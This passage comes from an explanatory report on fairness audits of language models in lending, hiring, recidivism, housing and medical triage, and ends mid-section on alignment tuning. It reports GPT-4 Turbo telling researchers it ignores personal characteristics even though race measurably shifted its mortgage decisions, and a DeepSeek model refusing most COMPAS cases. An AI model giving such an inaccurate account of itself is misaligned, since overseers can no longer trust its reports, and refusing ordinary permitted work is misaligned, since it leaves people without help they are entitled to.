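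Solved examples had the opposite effect on GPT-3.5, which started with large gaps. When Liu and colleagues put 50 randomly chosen cases into each prompt, the equal opportunity gap fell from 48.3 to 27.1 points on Adult and from 33.4 to 21.4 on COMPAS. When they reversed the answers in those examples, so that a high earner was labeled a low earner and vice versa, the gaps shrank to 3.7 and 7.7 points.

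Liu and colleagues take this as further evidence that the bias was inherent in GPT-3.5. But reversing the answers also cut accuracy to 68% for women and 61% for men on Adult, and to 48% for African Americans and 41% for everyone else on COMPAS. A model that can no longer distinguish likely reoffenders from other people will tend to show small gaps between groups, whatever associations it has learned. On German Credit, reversing the answers opened a 17-point gap in favour of the borrowers coded as women. The experiment with sex deleted is much better evidence, because it changed one relevant thing and left the task intact.

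Liu and colleagues used a single model and one prompt per dataset, and they warn that other models and prompts might behave differently.

### Five later models

Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on six tasks, each pairing a dataset with a protected attribute. They compared it with four conventional methods (logistic regression, random forest, support vector machine and neural network) trained on 80% of the records without fairness correction. The table shows absolute gaps averaged over three random test samples, and the conventional figures are also averaged over the four methods.

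| Task | Statistical parity: GPT-4o-mini | Conventional | Equal opportunity: GPT-4o-mini | Conventional | Average odds: GPT-4o-mini | Conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.262 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.096 | 0.169 | 0.086 |
| Adult, race | 0.213 | 0.098 | 0.161 | 0.077 | 0.159 | 0.057 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.236 | 0.284 | 0.149 | 0.221 | 0.182 | 0.259 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.608 | 0.287 | 0.778 | 0.236 | 0.623 | 0.257 |
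| Credit, sex | 0.087 | 0.021 | 0.194 | 0.011 | 0.124 | 0.018 |
| Credit, age | 0.018 | 0.053 | 0.023 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.047 |

GPT-4o-mini had larger gaps than the conventional models on four tasks and smaller gaps on two, COMPAS by sex and credit by age. The COMPAS result counts in its favour because it was about as accurate there as they were (64% against 65%). The credit result is less impressive because the model's average success rate across defaulters and non-defaulters was only 55.5%, where guessing would score 50%. The small age gap may therefore mostly reflect poor prediction.

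The racial gap on COMPAS is very large, at 0.778. By Li and colleagues' definition, this means that among defendants who did not reoffend, one racial group received the favourable prediction 78 percentage points more often than the other.

The 19.4-point equal opportunity gap between the sexes on the credit data appears to be mislabelled. If it were measured among customers who did not default, about 78% of the dataset, the statistical parity gap would have to be at least 13 points, but it is 8.7 in the table. The numbers are consistent if the 19.4 points refer to customers who defaulted. That would mean GPT-4o-mini was much better at identifying future defaulters of one sex than of the other, which is a different problem from turning down reliable customers.

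Li and colleagues also ran four stronger models on Adult:

| Model | Accuracy | Parity, sex | Equal opportunity, sex | Average odds, sex | Parity, race | Equal opportunity, race | Average odds, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 85% | 0.181 | 0.096 | 0.086 | 0.098 | 0.077 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 0.262 | 0.316 | 0.227 | 0.163 | 0.219 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 0.290 | 0.142 | 0.166 | 0.193 | 0.098 | 0.119 |
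| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 75% | 0.445 | 0.492 | 0.414 | 0.305 | 0.336 | 0.287 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 82% | 0.250 | 0.289 | 0.210 | 0.149 | 0.165 | 0.124 |

All four were less accurate than the conventional models and had larger gaps on every measure. More capable models were not reliably fairer. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o-mini, 83% against 77%, but its equal opportunity gap between the sexes was nearly twice as large. DeepSeek-v3.2's gap of 0.492 is close to the one Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 in 2023, though the two teams used different prompts.

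Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for the leading models released since then. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (September 2026) uses Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset, but only on three open models from 2025 (QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1). It compares their answers with and without written reasoning, and concludes that reasoning removes some biases but creates more. Without reasoning, the DeepSeek model refused to answer most of the COMPAS cases. This left 1,430 usable records out of about 5,000, so any gap calculated from them describes an unusual subset of defendants.

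### How much of the gap is already in the labels?

Men in Adult really did have high incomes more often than women, so even a good model will predict high incomes for more men. A little algebra shows how much of a statistical parity gap this can explain. If a group's base rate is b, its approval rate is

P(Ŷ = 1) = b · TPR + (1 − b) · FPR = FPR + b · (TPR − FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose both rates are the same for Greens and Blues. Subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's leaves

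SPD = (b_Green − b_Blue) · (TPR − FPR).

So with equal error rates, the parity gap is the gap in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR, which measures how well the model separates qualified people from unqualified ones. This factor is 1 for a perfect model, which reproduces the gap in the labels exactly, and 0 for a model that guesses, which has no parity gap.

Adult's base rates, from *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting*, are:

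| Group | People | High earners | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 32,650 | 9,918 | 30.4% |
| Women | 16,192 | 1,769 | 10.9% |
| White | 41,762 | 10,607 | 25.4% |
| Non-white | 7,080 | 1,080 | 15.3% |

The label gaps are therefore 19.5 points for sex and 10.1 for race. Li and colleagues do not list true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR), but they report the average of two shares for each model, the share of high earners classified correctly and the share of low earners classified correctly. Doubling that average and subtracting 1 gives TPR − FPR. For GPT-5 on the sex task, the average was 0.766, so TPR − FPR = 0.532. If GPT-5's error rates had been equal for men and women, its parity gap would have been 0.195 × 0.532 = 0.10, but the actual gap was 0.26.

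Base rates account for similar amounts in the other models, 10 to 12 points of the sex gap and 5 or 6 points of the race gap. That is about 40% of the sex gap for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen, but under a quarter for DeepSeek. The share of the race gap ranges from about a sixth (DeepSeek) to a third (Qwen). For the conventional models, base rates account for more than half of both gaps. Unequal error rates account for the rest. These are rough estimates, because Li and colleagues dropped incomplete records, which changes the base rates slightly.

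All five language models had wider parity gaps than the labels did, for both sex and race. The conventional models' gaps were slightly narrower than the labels', at 18.1 points for sex and 9.8 for race. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 had a sex gap of 39.9 points, about twice that of the labels.

Conventional models can also exaggerate the differences between groups in the labels, so not every exaggeration by a language model is prejudice it learned from text. In a version of COMPAS with 5,278 defendants, 60.9% of white defendants and 47.7% of non-white defendants did not reoffend, a gap of 13 points. Conventional models trained only on the records had a parity gap of 29 points, compared with 61 points for GPT-4o-mini.

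### Why qualified people can fare differently

Different base rates cannot explain an equal opportunity gap in the same way, because equal opportunity compares only qualified people. If error rates are equal across groups, the gap is zero however much the base rates differ. GPT-5's 32-point gap between high-earning women and men must therefore have another cause.

The model may be reacting to the person's sex itself. Liu and colleagues found clear signs of this in GPT-3.5, whose gap fell by 21 points when the prompt did not mention sex. Li and colleagues did not publish a similar test, so their figures don't show whether the later models also react to sex itself.

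Qualified people in the two groups may also have different records. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality. When the distribution of risk differs between groups, a single cut-off usually produces different error rates, even if the decision-maker is not biased. Suppose a model gives every applicant a score of 0.8 or 0.2, and the scores are accurate for both groups, so that 80% of applicants with the high score and 20% of those with the low score are qualified. The lender approves everyone above 0.5.

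| | Blues | Greens |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a score of 0.8 (all approved) | 60 | 20 |
| Applicants with a score of 0.2 (all refused) | 40 | 80 |
| Qualified in total | 48 + 8 = 56 | 16 + 16 = 32 |
| Qualified and approved | 48 | 16 |
| True positive rate | 86% | 50% |

Qualified Greens are approved at a rate 36 percentage points lower than qualified Blues, although the lender treats everyone with the same score alike, because half of the qualified Greens have files that look weak. The cut-off also turns a 24-point difference in base rates into a 40-point difference in approvals, which is one way a conventional model can exaggerate the difference between groups in the labels.

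This explanation probably accounts for some of the gap on Adult. The conventional models, which learned from the records alone, had an equal opportunity gap of 9.6 points between the sexes, so high-earning women in the data were evidently somewhat harder to recognise. But on the same kind of records, the language models' gaps ranged from 14 points for Gemini to 49 for DeepSeek. Gaps that large are avoidable, since the conventional models had a smaller one and were also more accurate. The excess does not measure prejudice alone, because a language model without training on the task may also weigh relevant facts badly or predict high incomes far too readily, and either mistake can affect one group more than another.

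### Balanced test sets

Some studies report much smaller gaps for language models, and Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the choice of test cases. Those studies used balanced test sets, which, unlike real populations, have equal numbers of high-earning women, low-earning women, high-earning men and low-earning men. Li and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on 512 balanced cases from Adult and on 512 drawn at random, three times each. The zero-shot parity gap between the sexes was 14.3 points on the balanced cases and 25.8 on the random ones.

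The formula above predicts a change of about this size. In a balanced set both groups have a base rate of 50%, so base rates no longer contribute to the gap. For GPT-4o-mini that contribution is about 10 points, close to the observed drop of 11.5. A bank that relied on the balanced result would badly underestimate the total difference in how the model would treat its actual male and female applicants.

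Li and colleagues also averaged the results of eight methods for making GPT-4o-mini fairer. Switching from balanced to random test cases raised the statistical parity gap by 138%, the equal opportunity gap by 50% and the average odds gap by 36%. They attribute these increases to the natural imbalance of the data, but that explanation fits well only for statistical parity. Adding more low-earning men to a test set should not change the share of high-earning women the model identifies.

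Small samples are a more likely cause of much of the rise in the other two measures. A random draw of 512 people from Adult contains about 18 high-earning women and 11 high-earning non-white people, whereas a balanced set has 128 in each category. A true positive rate based on 11 people varies widely by chance. Because Li and colleagues record the size of each gap but not its direction, chance differences in opposite directions do not cancel out, and the average gap grows. So although balanced sets misrepresent approval rates in the population, they estimate error rates better in a test of this size.

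### Correcting the models

Li and colleagues also asked which kind of model is easier to make fair. They applied eight correction methods to the conventional models. Some alter the training data or objective, others adjust the finished predictions, and two combine several models. For GPT-4o-mini, they used eight ways of choosing or changing 16 solved examples in the prompt, such as taking half from the disadvantaged group or searching for the set that gives the best mix of accuracy and fairness.

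The conventional models were fairer and more accurate than GPT-4o-mini. Averaged over the six tasks, their parity gap was 48% smaller, their equal opportunity gap 60% smaller and their average odds gap 52% smaller, while their accuracy was 11% higher. Their fairness advantage was statistically significant in 13 of 18 comparisons. On COMPAS by race, the best set of examples reduced GPT-4o-mini's equal opportunity gap from 77.8 points to 18.5. A conventional method that adjusts predictions to equalise error rates reached a gap of 2.2 points. Without correction, the conventional models had a gap of 23.6 points, which was still smaller than GPT-4o-mini's average of 49.1 after correction.

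Solved examples sometimes made predictions less fair. On credit by age, GPT-4o-mini's equal opportunity gap rose from 2.3 points to an average of 7.3 after correction. Among the stronger models on Adult, DeepSeek's gap between the sexes fell from 49.2 points to an average of 8.3, slightly below that of the corrected conventional models, while Gemini's rose from 14.2 to 18.6. Across the four stronger models, the conventional models were still significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons of fairness and accuracy.

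A prompt with 16 examples uses very little of the available data, so Li and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on the full training sets. This helped a great deal in most cases. GPT-4o-mini's equal opportunity gap between the sexes on Adult fell to 5.5 points, with 87% accuracy. But its gap by race on COMPAS was still 61.8 points after training on thousands of real outcomes, compared with 11.7 for the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Correcting the training data before fine-tuning reduced GPT-4o-mini's COMPAS gap to as little as 5.1 points. Across all the tasks, fine-tuned language models were not significantly fairer than corrected conventional models in any comparison. Each fine-tuning run cost about $8 and took about an hour.

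### Housing placements and case notes

The records discussed so far are short lists of facts. Social workers and lenders often have free text as well, which might give a language model more opportunities to use stereotypes. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, using records of 471 clients of a nonprofit that works with homeless people. They had two Llama models, with 17 and 70 billion parameters, predict the best housing each person would reach by 2021, from staying on the street to permanent supportive housing. Each model made predictions with and without summaries of outreach workers' notes.

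For fairness, they measured how far each group's true positive rate was from the overall rate, averaged over the four possible outcomes:

| Model | Accuracy without notes | With notes | Average gap without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 17B, zero-shot | 33% | 47% | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| Llama 70B, zero-shot | 23% | 31% | 0.012 | 0.039 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 70% | 69% | 0.071 | 0.021 |
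| Random forest | 61% | – | 0.071 | – |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the notes did not appear to add bias beyond what already exists in predictions from tables. The fine-tuned model's results support this conclusion well, since its gap fell by more than two thirds with the notes and its accuracy hardly changed. The zero-shot results support it less, since both average gaps rose slightly and may have been small to begin with because the models were so poor at the task. With four outcomes, random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

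The dataset is also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Lee and colleagues set aside 15% of the clients for testing, about 70 people, and men outnumbered women by roughly four to one. The notes were short and heavily redacted, with names and detailed locations generally removed. Lee and colleagues caution that longer, more narrative notes could give different results. Their audit is reassuring about this nonprofit's notes, but we can infer little from it about the large gaps on Adult and COMPAS, where the prompts contained no free text.

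### Mortgage applications in two neighbourhoods

Counterfactual tests avoid the problem of biased labels. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Hidden in the Reasons*, using 8,373 real US mortgage applications from 2023, each from a neighbourhood with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The altered version of each application kept the applicant's income, debts and loan the same but described a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The researchers matched the two neighbourhoods on relative income to within 10%, so the main difference was the percentage of minority residents, which the prompt stated.

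They tested four small open models in 15 combinations of state and minority group. In all 15, Llama-3.1-8B denied applications significantly more often when they came with a minority neighbourhood than with a white one. The gap was largest for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where it denied 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% of the same applications with a white neighbourhood. A version of Llama specialised for finance had significant gaps in 13 combinations, and Qwen2.5-7B had them in 11. The experiment shows that the neighbourhood changed the models' answers, but it cannot show whether creditworthy people were treated equally, because real lenders had denied all of these applications.

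Mistral-7B was the exception, with nearly identical denial rates for the two versions. But the models also had to choose reasons from the nine standard codes that US lenders report. When Mistral denied both versions of an application, it listed significantly more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version in 12 of the 15 combinations. Agarwal and colleagues point out that applicants learn from these reasons what to fix before reapplying, so a longer list can be a burden even when the decision is the same.

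## Are equally qualified applicants treated alike?

Tuned models don't always treat equally qualified applicants alike. When researchers give a model two applications that differ only in the applicant's name, sex or race, its answers often differ, usually by a small amount. Several hiring experiments found a slight preference for women, while a large one from November 2026 found that the direction of the preference depends on the occupation. In a detailed mortgage experiment, the models clearly disadvantaged Black applicants.

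### A method from studies of human employers

Economists developed this kind of test to detect discrimination by people. In a correspondence experiment, they answer real job adverts with invented applications whose names suggest different groups, and count the replies. In a well-known 2004 study by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with distinctively white names about 50% more often than applicants with distinctively Black names and comparable résumés. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to some of the largest US companies and found a callback gap of about two percentage points.

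The design carries over to language models almost unchanged. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) follows Kline, Rose and Walters as closely as possible, with 6,006 real job postings and four pairs of invented candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair have the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differ only in name. Computer scientists often call such a test an algorithm audit. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues point out in the supplement to their hiring study that economists tend to reserve "audit" for studies in which actors attend interviews in person.

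Testing a model has one big advantage over testing an employer. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so economists vary the résumés and compare averages. A researcher can clear a model's memory between requests and submit exactly the same file twice. For case i, the effect of the name on a yes-or-no decision is

d_i = Ŷ_i(Green name) − Ŷ_i(Blue name),

which is −1, 0 or 1. The average of d_i over all cases is the gap that the audit reports. Suppose 1,000 files produce 85 fewer approvals under Green names. The gap is −0.085, and the name changed at least 85 decisions. It may have changed more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

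This gap has the same form as the statistical parity difference. Base rates and proxies contributed to that difference on the census and COMPAS records, but they cannot contribute to this gap because both groups now have identical files.

### Teaching applications and paired résumés

In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler and colleagues took real applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district, altered them to suggest applicants of different races and genders, and asked several leading models of the time to rate each candidate's suitability. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* reports that the researchers changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts. The models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. The preprint, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring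 Decisions* (2024), reports that this pattern largely held when the researchers varied the documents the models saw and the description of the task. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that post-training produced the preference, but offer this only as a hypothesis.

Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between candidates instead of rating them. Each prompt contained a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again, so that any difference in the quality of the CVs would cancel out. Across 70 professions, every model chose the candidate with the woman's name more often. Overall, the models chose that candidate in 56.9% of comparisons, and did so more often when the CVs also stated the candidate's gender.

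When the models rated each CV separately, however, men and women came out nearly equal. The two results are compatible because equally good candidates can get the same rating, but a model asked to choose between them must pick one. Suppose a model leans towards women by a twentieth of a point on a ten-point scale. If it rates in whole numbers, a CV will nearly always get the same rating, say 8, under a man's or a woman's name. But when the model has to choose between two equally good candidates, little else separates them, so the same slight leaning can decide the choice. An employer who asks a model to pick a candidate may therefore see a preference that would hardly show in its ratings.

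Forced choices also depend on the order of the candidates. Rozado's models picked the first CV in the prompt 63.5% of the time, so its position mattered more than the name on it. *Fragile preferences* measured the effect in three models by first finding which position each model favoured when both candidates had the same gender. The table shows how often the candidate in that position won:

| Model | Same-gender pairs | One man, one woman |
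|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6% | 92.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.2% | 72.3% |

GPT-4o-mini also chose the woman in 54.8% of mixed pairs. If each pair appeared equally often in both orders, these figures are enough to separate the two effects. Let a be the chance that a woman in the favoured position wins, and b the chance that a man there wins. Then

(a + b)/2 = 0.928 and (a + 1 − b)/2 = 0.548,

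which gives a = 0.976 and b = 0.880. A woman in the favoured position would beat a man 97.6% of the time, but in the other position she would beat him only 12% of the time. The position is worth about 86 percentage points to her. Being a woman rather than a man is worth about 10.

Swapping the order stops this effect from distorting the comparison between men and women. If an audit always listed the woman first, a preference for the first CV could easily look like a preference for women. But the swap doesn't help a real applicant, whose CV appears in only one position and may lose because of it. A model can therefore treat men and women almost equally and still treat equally qualified applicants very differently because of the order of their CVs.

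Race and gender can also interact. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which five leading models scored about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than comparable men but scored Black men lower than comparable white men. A test of gender alone would have shown the advantage for women but not the penalty for Black men.

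### Mortgage applications with only the race changed

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, started from 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. They made six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores (640, 715 and 790), and sent all 6,000 prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Each prompt listed the loan, the property value, the applicant's income and debts, the state and, on its own line, the applicant's race. The model had to answer 1 to approve or 0 to deny, and choose an interest rate between 3% and 10%. The prompt included sample replies to show the format but no example applicants, so the decisions were still zero-shot.

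The researchers estimated the effect of race with the regression

y = β_C · CreditScore + β_B · Black + φ_i + u.

Here y is the model's recommendation, Black is 1 or 0, and u is the error. Each original application has its own constant, φ_i, which absorbs everything that stays the same across its six versions, such as income and loan size. β_B therefore measures differences only between versions of the same application.

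When the applicant was Black, GPT-4 Turbo was 8.5 percentage points less likely to recommend approval and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. When Bowen and colleagues asked the model whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications, it replied that its responses "do not take into account any personal characteristics of individuals".

They express the approval gap in credit score points in two ways. In their regression, changing race from white to Black has about the same effect as taking 120 points off a white applicant's credit score. In their introduction, they say that Black applicants would need scores about 52 points higher to be approved as often as white applicants. The figures probably differ because credit scores affected the model's approvals much more for Black applicants, so fewer points would close the gap.

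The approval gap was widest for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, one standard deviation below the average, it was 13.3 percentage points. At 776, one standard deviation above the average, the estimates imply a gap of 3.7 points. Some narrowing is expected because the model approved nearly all strong applications, which left little room for a difference. But the interest rate gap also narrowed, from 0.47 points to 0.24, and the high approval rate cannot explain that. Bowen and colleagues calculate that, on an average loan of $334,000, a Black borrower with a score of 654 would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years than a white borrower with the same finances.

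Hispanic applicants also did worse than white ones, though by less, and older applicants did worse than younger ones. The researchers found no strong evidence of a difference between white and Asian applicants or between men and women. They saw similar patterns in eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and no sign that better models were reliably fairer. The disparities remained when they replaced the race line with a name or city that signalled race. However, Tripathy and Buckmann found no difference in decisions between racially associated names in their own mortgage test of open-weight models.

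Bowen and colleagues checked whether race carries information about repayment that the rest of the loan file lacks, using a separate set of approved loans with known credit scores and repayment histories. Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates. When the prompt omitted race, the model's suggested interest rates showed no racial gap after the researchers adjusted for credit risk. When it included the borrower's actual race, the model suggested substantially higher rates for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with the same credit quality. Repayment in these data does not justify that penalty.

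### Opposite gaps across 98 occupations

Researchers at Bocconi University published a study of hiring in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2026. They had language models both write and judge résumés, because applicants and employers may both use them. *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026) lists the models as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. The models produced 35,280 résumés, with each model writing 60 for each of 98 US occupations. The researchers randomly assigned a gender in each prompt and kept the other instructions the same.

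The model introduced bias when it wrote the résumés. Those it wrote for women put more emphasis on friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and a classifier trained on the remaining text correctly guessed 81% of the time whether the model had been writing for a man or a woman. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes that this figure comes from experimental texts and doesn't measure how easily an employer could identify a real applicant's gender.

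At the screening stage, the average gap between women's and men's scores was close to zero. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. Part of the difference came from the wording of the résumés. Another part came from the stated gender, since the models could score the same résumé differently when the researchers changed only the gender.

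The researchers also simulated a shortlist. In the occupations with the fewest women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's. A cut-off explains how such small differences in scores can matter. If scores follow a bell curve and one group's scores are lower by a small fraction d of a standard deviation, its pass rate falls by roughly

φ(z) · d,

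where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off. When half the candidates pass, φ(z) is about 0.40, so a shift of 0.12 standard deviations would be enough to produce a 4.8-point gap. Nobody would notice a shift that small by comparing a few résumés, but it could affect many people at a company that screens thousands.

When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models also recommended salaries that were on average 1.6% lower for women, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. The difference could reach about $186 a month in occupations where men's and women's earnings already differ widely. A woman who treats the recommended figure as objective may ask for less than she could get.

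In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, compares the models to a mirror of the labour market, which penalises whichever sex is in the minority in an occupation. He stresses that the differences are small and that the pay gap is far below the real one. He also argues that auditors should test each occupation separately, because a system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular job.

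### Patients with the same symptoms

In medicine, researchers change the description of a patient and keep the clinical facts the same. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real. Each case had 32 versions, one with no social information and 31 that placed the patient in a particular group. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs.

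The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients whom the prompt described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary. They also recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients with high incomes, while for poorer patients they often recommended basic tests or none.

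These medical recommendations are harder to classify as favourable or unfavourable than loan decisions. A scan can find a serious illness, but an unnecessary invasive procedure exposes a patient to risk, and an unwarranted psychiatric assessment can delay proper treatment, so a higher rate of intervention may be the worse outcome. The experiment does show that the models' advice changed for reasons unrelated to the patient's symptoms.

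Similar problems could arise when a model decides who provides the care. *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation in Large-Language-Model-Assisted Nursing Allocation* applies a counterfactual test to the choice of nurse, using the example of China's Internet Plus Nursing Service, through which patients request registered nurses for care at home. A difference by gender is sometimes appropriate here, since some patients reasonably want a nurse of their own sex for intimate care, so an auditor has to decide in advance when the patient's gender is relevant.

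### Why the audits disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of occupation. Most US schoolteachers are women, so the small advantage for women that Gaebler and colleagues found is what one would expect from the Bocconi results. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar pattern with a single model and more than 14,000 invented CVs, designed to represent the Mexican labour market. When they changed only the name and stated gender, women's CVs for truck driving jobs scored higher when presented as men's, while men's CVs for nursing or primary school teaching jobs scored higher when presented as women's. But occupation does not explain why the models Gaebler and colleagues tested favoured non-white candidates, or why models favoured women in Rozado's comparisons across 70 professions.

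The result also depends on what the model is asked, since a model can prefer a woman for a job and still advise her to ask for less money. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) tested pay advice with 6,000 queries that stated the applicant's gender. Men got higher pay recommendations in every combination of occupation and age, by $2,408 on average (95% confidence interval $2,097 to $2,720). A second experiment signalled gender only through names, with 20,000 queries to each of four models. All four recommended more for men, but the gap varied so much between models that the overall average depends on how the models are weighted.

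Results can differ depending on whether an attribute is stated or only suggested by a name. Names are a weaker signal, since a model may not connect them with a group, and they also hint at age, class and region. The models Rozado tested favoured women more strongly when the CV stated the candidate's gender, and Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic also found larger effects with stated attributes than with names. When the Bocconi study used names instead of stated genders, five of the six models still recommended less pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 switched to recommending more.

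Models can also differ when the test is the same. In *Artificial Intelligence and Discrimination*, Busetta and Campolo gave six models short descriptions of invented job candidates. They found no gender bias in any of the models, but signs of ethnic discrimination in ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, to varying degrees. A result for "language models" may therefore depend heavily on which ones the researchers picked, and developers replace their models every few months.

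The Bocconi project's main finding changed between an early summary and the published study. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), registered in May 2024, describes a plan to generate 45,000 CVs using prompts that present the job seeker as a woman, present the job seeker as a man, or leave the gender out. An early summary by Elass reported that the models discriminated against women. The published study used newer models and found almost no average gap in screening scores. Tuning may have improved, but the researchers may also have changed the occupations or prompts, so the two results do not establish a trend.

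Even telling models to be fair has had inconsistent effects. Bowen and colleagues added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" to their mortgage prompt. The approval gap disappeared, and the interest rate gap fell from 0.35 points to 0.14. In the Bocconi study, asking for gender neutrality changed almost nothing, but asking the models to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20% in every occupation. One possible reason is that the mortgage prompt gave the applicant's race on an obvious line that the model could ignore, whereas the wording of the résumés also indicated gender. This can be only part of the explanation, because the Bocconi models also responded to the stated gender itself.

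### What invented applicants leave out

An audit changes only the protected attribute, so it supports a strong but narrow causal claim. Real women and men do not submit identical files, and swapping names cannot detect a proxy such as the three-year job rule in the earlier loan example. The Bocconi study avoided part of this problem by having the models write the résumés, which could then differ between women and men. When the most detailed prompts gave full information about a candidate's education and experience, the models wrote more similar résumés for women and men, but the bias in scoring remained.

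Invented files can also be unrealistic. Bowen and colleagues gave every real application the same three credit scores in turn, because the public data do not include the applicants' scores. This let them measure how the effect of race changes with credit quality, but some of the combinations of income, debt and credit score would be unusual at a real bank. The share of weak applications in a test also affects its average gap, because the model penalised Black applicants most when their credit was poor. A bank with mostly excellent applicants might see a gap well below 8.5 points.

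Most test prompts are simpler than the ones a company would use. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that adding realistic details about the employer could produce racial and gender differences that did not appear with a plain prompt. Finding no bias with a short prompt is therefore weak evidence that a hiring tool with pages of instructions is unbiased. Tests can also overstate bias. Bowen and colleagues do not expect banks to use general-purpose models directly for mortgage decisions, and a lender's own system might never show the model an applicant's race.

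Invented applicants have no job performance or loan repayment to measure, so an audit that uses them cannot show which of two different decisions was correct. Bowen and colleagues needed separate records of real loans to check repayment.

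## Does alignment tuning reduce the bias or add to it?

Alignment tuning reduces some biases and adds to others. In the largest comparison of base models with their own tuned versions, tuning increased small advantages for women and Black job candidates and a small penalty for disabled ones. In a second comparison, most tuned models penalised older applicants more than their base versions did, but tuning removed a penalty against Black applicants in two models. Most of these changes are a few percentage points. They are also hard to interpret, because tuning makes models much better at judging candidates, and a model that can't judge candidates will look fair.

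Testing finished models cannot show where their preferences came from, so Gaebler and colleagues could only guess that post-training caused the models' preferences among teaching applicants. Answering the question requires comparing the same model before and after tuning.

### Ten models before and after tuning

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 20 tuned and 9 base models on hiring decisions in 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. The models include ten matched pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families (two tuned Qwen models share a base).

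For each occupation, the researchers invented 100 candidates, using government data on the education, experience and skills the job requires. They wrote eight versions of every résumé, one for each combination of gender, race (Black or white) and disability status, and stated these traits explicitly in a short block of personal details. Each model received 400 pairs of candidates per occupation and answered "1" or "2" for each pair, for a total of 70,800 decisions per model.

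The two candidates in a pair differed in qualifications as well as demographics, so the researchers used a regression to separate the influences:

log[P(choose i) / P(choose j)] = Σ β_d Δd + δ·ΔX + λΔp.

Here Δd is the difference in group membership, for example 1 if candidate i is a woman and j is a man. ΔX covers education, work experience, grades and skills, and Δp covers the order of the résumés. The coefficient β_d is the log discrimination ratio. Raising e to the power β_d gives the ratio of how often the model chooses each of two equally qualified candidates.

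Across the 20 tuned models, β was 0.119 for women, which means the models chose a woman 13% more often than an equally qualified man (e^0.119 ≈ 1.13), or in about 53% of choices between the two. They chose Black candidates 8% more often than white ones (β = 0.079) and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones (β = −0.066).

The ten matched pairs show how much of this tuning added:

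| Group | β, base | Added by tuning | β, tuned | Wins against an equal rival, base | Wins, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.026 | +0.101 | 0.126 | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Black candidates | 0.019 | +0.077 | 0.096 | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Disabled candidates | −0.035 | −0.053 | −0.087 | 49.1% | 47.8% |

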